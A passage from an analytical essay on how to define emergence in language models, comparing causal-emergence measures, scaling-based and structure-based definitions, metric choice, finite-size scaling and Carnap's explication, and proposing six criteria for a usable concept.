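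To calculate it, one first imagines starting the system in each state equally often. Averaged over the four starts, each state then has a probability of 1/4 at the next step. The next stage is to compare the probabilities that follow each particular start with this average. After state 1, three states have a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/4, so knowing the start is worth log₂(1/3 ÷ 1/4), or 0.415 bits. The same goes for states 2 and 3. After state 4, one state has a probability of 1 instead of 1/4, which is worth log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The effective information is the average over the four starts:

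(0.415 + 0.415 + 0.415 + 2) ÷ 4 = 0.81 bits

Now suppose we merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A and call state 4 B. Each state then always leads to itself. If we start in A and B equally often, each also follows half the time, so knowing the start gives log₂ 2, or 1 bit, of information about the next state. This is 0.19 bits more than the four-state description gives. Hoel calls such a gain causal emergence.

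The gain grows with the number of states the system wanders among. With 999 wandering states and one fixed state, the detailed description scores only 0.01 bits, while the two-state description still scores 1 bit. But a coarser description can also score lower than the detailed one. The survey describes a network of four on-off elements that scored 1.15 bits in full detail, 1.55 under one grouping and 0.18 under another.

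The main criticism is that these scores assume a uniform distribution of interventions, meaning that one sets the system to every state equally often. Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, calls the gain a "normalization issue". In the detailed calculation, the system starts in state 4 a quarter of the time. In the two-state calculation, it starts in B half the time, although B is the same state. If both descriptions use the same starting probabilities, the difference disappears:

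| How often the system starts in state 4 | Detailed description | Two-state description |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Aaronson's argument applies generally because anyone who knows the detailed state can work out which group it belongs to, so the detailed description is never worse for prediction. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that the uniform distribution is "extraneous to the system". They also find Hoel's interventions ambiguous, since setting the system to A could mean setting it to state 1, 2 or 3. The choice makes no difference in this example because all three states behave alike, but in other systems the result could depend on which one we choose. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), later researchers also required the coarse states to predict the detailed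 ones to a set accuracy.

In *Quantifying emergent complexity*, Hoel (2026) accepts that a theory of emergence should not depend on this assumption. He still recommends a uniform distribution at each level because without one, he argues, the strength of the connection between a light switch and a bulb would depend on how many atoms they contain. His new version divides the information by the maximum that a system with that many states could carry. In the four-state example, both descriptions carry 0.81 bits if they use the same starting probabilities. The maximum is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two, so the detailed description scores 0.41 and the short one 0.81.

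A critic could reply that the gain still comes from the quantity Hoel divides by. This is a good objection to the claim that higher levels have extra causal power. It matters much less for Krakauer and colleagues' question, which is whether a shorter description loses anything important. Here the shorter description keeps all the information about the next step and needs half as many bits to specify a state.

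This method would be very hard to apply directly to a language model. There are 15 ways to group four states, 4,140 ways to group eight, and about 50 trillion ways to group twenty. A language model's internal state consists of thousands of continuous numbers. Hoel describes shortcuts that avoid checking every grouping, but for a large network researchers would probably still have to propose promising variables themselves, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board.

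### Is every deep network emergent?

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) argues that no such search is necessary. He says deep neural networks are emergent systems throughout, because their abilities come from many simple neurons interacting nonlinearly. A network that recognises cats has no cat-recognising neuron, and nobody can derive the ability by analysing neurons one at a time. He thinks the only way to find out which abilities training will produce is to train the network, and he compares this to Bedau's weak emergence.

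Havlík also has a good argument against the scaling sense. If developers had only ever built large models, there would be no small models to compare them with, so nobody could call any ability emergent by that definition. Yet the abilities and their causes would be the same. He rejects explanations based on in-context learning for a similar reason. The neurons process both the solved examples and the question that follows simply as input, and the response always depends on the whole network.

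To show how unpredictable networks are, Havlík cites a finding that changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion can alter the outcome of training as much as choosing all new starting weights. But this finding is about individual networks and may not apply to their abilities. Networks with different starting weights often learn much the same skills, which suggests that most of the details do not matter for those skills, as a coarse-grained description requires.

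Havlík quotes a comparison by Jared Kaplan and colleagues between scaling laws and the ideal gas law. A scaling law predicts a model's loss without any information about individual weights, so it is a fairly good candidate for an effective theory. In the coarse-graining sense, the smooth, predictable curve may therefore be a better example of emergence than the abilities that depart from it, although the scaling sense reserves the word for those abilities.

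Havlík's position has the same weakness as Bedau's test, because it excludes almost nothing, not even a network's failures. He wants to define emergence by the "inner dynamic transformation of information" in a network, but doubts that describing the mechanism in more detail could ever explain the network's abilities. It is hard to think of an experiment that would count against his view.

Krakauer and colleagues ask for evidence that researchers could fail to find, but their test is also loose, because it requires only "at least some" of five conditions, and in their conclusion only one or more. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the few directions along which a set of measurements varies most. It arguably meets two of the conditions, because it compresses the data and discovers a new basis, yet few people would call it emergent. It may also meet the minimum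 requirement of a shorter description that still predicts, since a few directions often predict most of the data. Two researchers could also agree on every fact about Othello-GPT and still disagree about whether it is emergent, because one gives more weight to its internal board and the other to the thousands of rules that produce that board.

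## What would make emergence a stable scientific concept?

Zichao Wei argues that the scaling sense of emergence is unreliable because the jumps appear or disappear depending on the metric. That is true of many of the 2022 cases, but well-established concepts in physics also depend on what one measures, so this dependence alone doesn't make the concept unreliable.

While ice melts in a glass, its temperature stays at 0 °C and its mass stays the same, but its density rises by about 9 per cent. Someone with only a thermometer and a set of scales would not detect the melting. In manganese oxide, a less familiar example, the atoms line up magnetically below about −155 °C, but each layer points the opposite way from the next. The layers cancel out, so the net magnetisation, the order parameter for iron, is zero both above and below the transition. Physicists instead measure the difference in magnetisation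 between alternate layers, because the alternating pattern is the structure that forms.

A transition can also look gradual in one quantity and dramatic in another. As a fridge magnet warms to about 450 °C, its magnetisation falls continuously to zero. But as Rizi (2025) explains in *What is emergence, after all?*, the correlation length, roughly the distance over which fluctuations in the atoms' magnetic directions are correlated, grows without limit.

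In these cases physicists can explain why one quantity changes and another does not. The 2022 list was mostly based on the standard metric for each benchmark, with no comparable reason to expect a change in that metric and not in others. Zichao Wei's complaint about the list is a good one, but researchers can address it by justifying their choice of metric, without giving up the concept of emergence.

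His own grid would fail a strict yardstick test, because on subject-verb agreement its variance indicates strong order but its correlation with the chart indicates only weak order. He also had 22 correlations to choose from, since each cell holds two numbers and the grammar has 11 categories. His main figure compares the first number with the category for complete expressions. This choice is sensible because training used the first number in the corner cell to signal whether the whole sequence was legal. Other metrics need a similar justification.

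### Does the score measure the ability?

Psychologists have worked on this problem since the 1950s. A test has construct validity if it measures the unobservable thing it is supposed to measure, such as anxiety. The classic paper, Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), followed four years of work by a committee deciding what researchers should investigate before publishing a test.

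*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles about language-model benchmarks, warns that weak links between a task and the phenomenon it is meant to measure can lead to poorly supported scientific claims. Rogers and Luccioni see this weakness in the 2022 work on emergence, which assumes that its tasks have construct validity. They add that BIG-bench adds to the confusion by naming some datasets as if they were tasks. One dataset is called "IPA transliterate", which makes it easy to report a jump in scores on that dataset as the arrival of a general ability to transliterate.

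A real jump in a benchmark score can reflect something other than the ability the benchmark is meant to test. For example, Zhao and colleagues found separate clusters of MMLU scores, but these largely reflected whether models used the right answer format rather than how much knowledge they had.

Researchers could check a claim that addition emerges at a certain model size by testing addition in several ways, for example with numbers written as digits and as words. If the claim is right, the scores should all rise at about that size. Researchers should also test a task that uses the same format but needs no arithmetic, such as copying a three-digit number. If copying improves at that size too, the model may only have learned to write numbers.

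### Carnap's standards for a concept

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed standards for concepts, whereas construct validity concerns tests. His standards were part of what he called explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one for some purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists four. The new concept should be similar to the old one in its intended uses, exact, fruitful (useful for stating laws and connecting theories) and, once it meets the other three standards, as simple as possible. All four are matters of degree. Some similarity can be sacrificed to meet the other standards better, as when biologists stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower concept was more useful to them.

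Jason Wei and colleagues' definition does well on similarity, at least within machine learning, where *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that it is still the most widely used. It is also simple. It does worse on exactness, because it doesn't specify a metric, and on fruitfulness, because the emergent tasks turned out to have little else in common.

Zichao Wei's four conditions are much more exact, but they are open to an objection Peter Strawson made to Carnap. Strawson argued that replacing a concept changes the subject without solving the problems people had with the old one. Carnap replied that many such problems come from vague wording and disappear once the wording is precise.

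Both positions have merit. Whether GPT-3's arithmetic is "really" emergent is mostly a question about wording, and specifying a sense of the term settles it. But a definition that excludes every transformer in advance can't help answer the factual question of whether larger models organise arithmetic differently from smaller ones.

### Cho's test and the problem of straightening

In *Defining emergence*, the machine-learning researcher Kyunghyun Cho includes the choice of metric in the definition of emergence. Cho starts with three variables: x, the quantity researchers vary, such as the number of parameters; y, the quantity they observe, such as accuracy; and z, everything they don't control, such as the random seed.

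In Cho's weaker version, a researcher trains several networks at each size, averages their scores, and finds the two neighbouring sizes between which the average changes most. If this change exceeds all the others by a chosen margin, the score counts as emergent. Cho calls this subjective because the researcher chooses the axes, the margin and the spacing of the sizes. His stronger version requires a steepest point under a whole set of transformations of both axes. For example, one could replace the number of training steps with the overall size of the network's weights, which grows almost steadily during training.

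GPT-3's scores for three-digit addition, which rise from 1 to 8 to 80 per cent, show why this matters. The steeper of the two rises depends on the plot:

| Plot | From 6 to 13 billion parameters | From 13 to 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against parameters | 1.0 point per billion | 0.4 points per billion |
| Accuracy against the logarithm of parameters | 21 points per tenfold increase | 64 points per tenfold increase |
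| Log-odds against the logarithm of parameters | 6.4 per tenfold increase | 3.4 per tenfold increase |

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of a right answer to the chance of a wrong one. The jump falls between 13 and 175 billion parameters only in the middle plot, which is the usual one. Cho's wording requires only that each plot have a steepest point. A useful test would also have to require that point to stay in the same place across the plots.

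A more serious difficulty is deciding which transformations to include. Cho says the set should be neither so narrow that the two versions coincide nor so broad that nothing ever passes. By that standard, the set he suggests, all order-preserving transformations with some allowance for noise, is too broad. Suppose a score rises smoothly with model size. One order-preserving transformation replaces each score with the size of the model that would earn it. Plotted against model size, the result is a straight line with no steepest point, however abrupt the original curve was. Similarly, taking the Lth root turns the pᴸ curve for exact match back into p.

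A true break in the curve would survive any continuous transformation. But researchers test only a finite number of models, and one can always draw a smooth curve through a finite number of points. The pattern that survives best is a dip followed by a rise, because no order-preserving transformation can reverse which of two scores is higher, but few people mean that pattern when they talk about emergence.

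Researchers therefore have to choose the "reasonable" transformations before they see the results, and base the choice on the task. For addition, they might choose the exact-match rate, the log-probability of the right answer and the numerical size of the error. They could plot each against the logarithm of parameters and of training computation, and require the change to appear at roughly the same place in all six plots. Cho also suggests counting how many times researchers can take the logarithm of y before the emergence disappears. This would give a degree of emergence instead of a yes or no, but researchers would still have to explain why logarithms are the right transformation.

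Cho rightly includes chance in the definition, but he averages the results across runs. He considered using the best or worst run instead and decided that the choice was minor. Zhao and colleagues' experiments suggest that it matters, because their averages hid separate clusters of successful and failed runs.

Cho thinks fully objective emergence is possible only in very restricted settings. He, Laura Graesser and Douwe Kiela found that communicating agents developed a symmetric protocol between pairs only if there were at least three agents. The number of agents is a whole number and communication either succeeds or fails, so neither can be transformed to make the change look gradual. He finds such cases less interesting for the same reason.

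### Does the change sharpen as the system grows?

Physicists also use finite-size scaling to tell a transition from a curve that merely looks steep. They measure the change in systems of several sizes and check whether it gets sharper as the system grows, and at the rate theory predicts.

Rizi's example of a random network shows what to look for. The network has N points, and each pair is connected with the same small probability. In a very large network, the largest cluster contains a negligible share of the points if they average fewer than one connection each, but about 58 per cent if they average 1.5. In a network of 1,000 points, the change is spread over a range of roughly 10 per cent around one connection per point. The width of this range is inversely proportional to the cube root of N, so it is about 1 per cent for a million points and 0.1 per cent for a billion.

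Under a simple scaling law, longer answers shift a steep curve caused by exact-match scoring but don't make it steeper on a logarithmic axis. If the curve did get steeper, that would be evidence of something more than the metric.

The check is awkward to apply to language models because it needs one quantity that drives the change and a separate one that measures the size of the system. For iron, these are the temperature and the number of atoms. A plot of ability against model size uses the number of parameters for both. Researchers could instead use the amount of training data as the driving quantity and repeat the experiment with networks of several widths. If an ability develops over a smaller share of training as the networks get wider, that would suggest a collective change. The 2022 catalogue lacks the data for this test because it mostly compares one finished model per size.

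Lubana and colleagues note that the percolation transition in their theory sharpens as the number of components increases. These components are the nouns and properties of their invented language, not the network's parameters. Their experiments tested a different prediction, that adding properties delays the bend. The range they covered was probably too small to show much sharpening.

Emergence doesn't always involve a phase transition, which is what finite-size scaling tests for. The bulk description of a gas, for example, becomes reliable gradually, and Rizi points out that the origin of life does not fit neatly into the physics of phase transitions. A definition of emergence should therefore not require that a change sharpen as the system grows, but anyone who calls a jump in a test score a phase transition should be prepared to look for that sharpening.

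### Six criteria

These standards and the weaknesses of the existing definitions suggest six criteria. None of the researchers discussed here proposes all six.

1. Whether something is emergent should not depend on who is surprised by it. Otherwise an ability could stop being emergent because somebody improved a forecast.
2. The change should appear at about the same place under every metric that researchers can justify beforehand.
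3. It should recur with different seeds. If only some runs succeed, the share that succeeds should be repeatable.
4. Researchers should measure the structure that forms separately from the performance it is supposed to explain. Without this, "reorganisation" is only another name for a higher score.
5. The definition should exclude some cases, but it should not rule out in advance the systems that the field wants to study.
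6. Calling something emergent should lead to new predictions.

Physics sets a high standard for the last of these. As Rizi explains, a liquid turning into a gas and a magnet losing its magnetism belong to the same universality class, so the same mathematics describes both near the critical point. A physicist who has measured one of them near that point can predict much about the other, although they are made of different things. Machine-learning researchers have no such classes for models' abilities.

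| Criterion | Jason Wei and colleagues | Lubana and colleagues | Krakauer and colleagues | Zichao Wei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of surprise | Partly: what one can extrapolate depends on the forecaster | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stable across justified metrics | No: any metric will do | Partly: needs several tasks, but "nonlinear" depends on the axes | Partly: no set measure of compression | Partly: no set measure of order |
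| Repeatable across seeds | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Structure measured separately | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Excludes some cases but not the field's own | Yes | Partly: "structure" is informal | Partly: "at least some" of five conditions is loose | No: excludes transformers |
| New predictions | No | Yes, with mixed results | Partly: a theory of the high-level variables would make them | No |

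Jason Wei and colleagues could easily improve their definition by dropping the clause about extrapolation, naming the metrics and training several models at each size. The definition would then clearly describe a threshold, but it still would not explain what had changed inside the model or help researchers predict what to expect next.

None of the four definitions mentions seeds, but Zichao Wei trained ten grids, and Lubana and colleagues averaged their results over three runs. For models that cost millions of dollars to train, researchers will probably have to accept weaker evidence, such as agreement between models from different developers.

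Lubana and colleagues' definition is the best of these, mainly because it ties the change in performance to something that can be measured separately. They suggest finding what several suddenly improving tasks have in common, building a test for that shared structure, and using the test to estimate when a separate training run will improve. Their percolation theory also led to a prediction about timing, which was right for descriptions but wrong for unscrambling. Because the definition can lead to predictions that turn out to be wrong, it is more useful to scientists than one that leads to no predictions.

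Outside artificial languages, their advantage is smaller because nobody knows which structures to test for. Krakauer and colleagues have the same problem. They could tighten their test by always requiring the shorter predictive description and treating the five conditions as different kinds of evidence for it.

Zichao Wei's conditions are the easiest to check, since one can read most of them off a network's design. But they exclude transformers, and he argues that they also exclude deep convolutional networks, whose fixed number of layers determines how many rounds of communication take place. The image network that Guth and Ménard studied would therefore not qualify, even though they found a reorganisation of its weights.

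### Three cases

The fifth criterion applies only to definitions. The others can be used to judge individual claims.

GPT-3's three-digit addition is a weak example of emergence. The largest model could clearly do something that the smaller ones mostly couldn't, and this is still true now that nobody finds it surprising. But the location of the jump depends on the axes, the evidence comes from one model per size, and outside researchers could not inspect the weights to look for a method of adding. Researchers could at least have tested for such a method through the model's answers. If the largest model had learned one, it should have done about as well on rare pairs of numbers as on common ones, and its errors should have been concentrated in sums with several carries. A model that relied on remembered sums would show a different pattern.

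The case for sequence repetition in the Pythia models is much stronger. The ability appeared with every seed at the two largest model sizes, and Baherwani and colleagues traced it to attention patterns that they could measure separately from the score.

The metric is the weak point. The evidence would be stronger if it included the log-probability of the correct token as well as the probability, measured at more frequent checkpoints. It is also unclear how general the new structure is. If a single mechanism handled repetition, the model should have become able to solve all such sequences at about the same time, but the timing and the important attention heads varied between prompts.

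The self-organising grid does well on repeatability, and Zichao Wei measured its pattern separately from accuracy. But the pattern explains less of the performance than one would hope. Without the chart's half of the grid, accuracy was still 85 per cent, which Wei calls a "heuristic floor", meaning roughly what the grid can achieve by shortcuts. Freezing a random 90 per cent of the cells, however, brought accuracy down to 60 per cent, so 85 per cent is not a floor for every kind of damage.

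The grid does suggest a good prediction. If order appears only when a task needs hierarchical analysis, a grid trained on arithmetic without nested brackets should not develop it. This prediction comes from Zichao Wei's comparison of languages and does not follow from his definition. He acknowledges that he has no clear theory of how the local rule produces the pattern.

Different definitions can give opposite answers about whether these cases count as emergence. The grid is the only one of the three that Zichao Wei's conditions allow. It is also the only one that clearly fails Jason Wei and colleagues' definition, because all four sizes of the rule that Zichao Wei tested could do the task.

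### Does the word explain anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, criticised the word long before the dispute over language models. His 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence* argues that the usual definition, high-level behaviour arising from the interaction of many low-level elements, fits everything larger than a quark. He says that people who call intelligence emergent feel they have learned something, but "can make no new predictions". He suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence and checking whether the meaning changes.

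Yudkowsky objects to the noun "emergence" and the adjective "emergent," but he accepts "emerges from" when a specific model follows, as in the statement that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms according to quantum electrodynamics. The explanation there comes from the physics, so "arises from" would work equally well.

Calling an ability emergent does not explain it. Jason Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. Under that definition, saying that GPT-3 can add and its smaller versions can't "because addition is an emergent ability" only repeats the observation.

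But a word can be useful without explaining anything. Physicists used the word "superconductivity" for decades before they could explain the phenomenon, and the name helped them collect the facts that a theory had to account for. "Emergence" can likewise name a change that needs explaining. Calling something emergent can also rule out some explanations. A traffic jam that is emergent in the self-organisation sense comes from the way drivers react to one another, not from a crash further up the road.

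This defence works only if the word picks out some things and leaves out others. A reader commenting on *The Reality of Emergence*, a later defence of the term, pointed out that if an emergent property is any property that the parts lack, the distance between two oranges is emergent. The reader also complained that people defend the word with this harmless definition and then use it for the much more mysterious idea that a complicated enough system is bound to produce intelligence. Researchers make a similar shift when they define emergence as a difference between large and small models and then describe it as a phase transition.

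### One definition, several senses or none

The simplest policy would be for everyone to adopt one definition. McKenzie's definition, based on novelty alone, allows comparisons between very different fields but is too broad to meet the fifth criterion. A narrower definition, such as Lubana and colleagues', would be more informative but would leave out most of what people in other sciences call emergent. Lubana and colleagues say that theirs is only one possible definition and that they did not try to capture abilities that arise without explicit supervision.

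At the other extreme, researchers could drop the word, as the philosopher John Heil recommends. In *Emergence explains nothing and is bad science*, he compares emergence with causation. Philosophers disagree about what causation is, but they agree on many examples of it, so their rival theories are about the same subject. Rival accounts of emergence seem to him to describe entirely different phenomena. The dispute between the two Weis fits this well, since neither one's standard example counts as emergent for the other.

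Many machine-learning papers could drop the word "emergence" and lose little. Krakauer and colleagues think that "learning, inference, compression, and perhaps development" are adequate for most of what researchers have called emergent in language models. Physics and complex-systems science would lose more, because there the term is tied to order parameters and effective theories. Researchers are also unlikely to abandon the word. Rizi's chart of word frequencies in English books shows "emergence" and "emergent" rising up to 2022 relative to other terms from the study of complexity.

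The third policy is to keep several senses and label them. Carnap accepted that one vague concept can have several good replacements for different purposes, and his work on scientific confirmation shows how much this can help. "Confirming" a hypothesis can mean making it likely or making it more likely than before. A positive test that raises the chance of a rare disease from 0.1 to 2 per cent confirms the disease only in the second sense.

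Confusing the two senses of "confirm" leads to absurd conclusions. Learning that it rained makes the statement "it rained and the moon is made of cheese" likelier than before, so it confirms that statement in the second sense. In the first sense, evidence that confirms a statement by making it likely also confirms everything the statement implies. This rule doesn't hold for the second sense, and applying it there would mean that rain confirms that the moon is made of cheese. Carnap resolved the paradox by separating the two senses.

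Arguments about emergence can go wrong when they switch between senses of the word without saying so. For example, GPT-3's addition is emergent in the scaling sense, while emergence in the coarse-graining sense requires a system to reorganise. These premises don't show that GPT-3 reorganised when it learned to add, but they can seem to if both use the same word without specifying the sense.

Labelling the senses is the best of the three policies, and Rogers and Luccioni's advice that papers should define their vague terms is a practical way to begin. Labels can get lost when other people summarise a paper, so it would help to avoid the word "emergence" when a plain description is available. "Models with at least 13 billion parameters beat chance on exact match, and smaller ones did not" covers everything the scaling sense can support and names the metric. The word is more useful when researchers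 have also measured a new structure and can say what it predicts.
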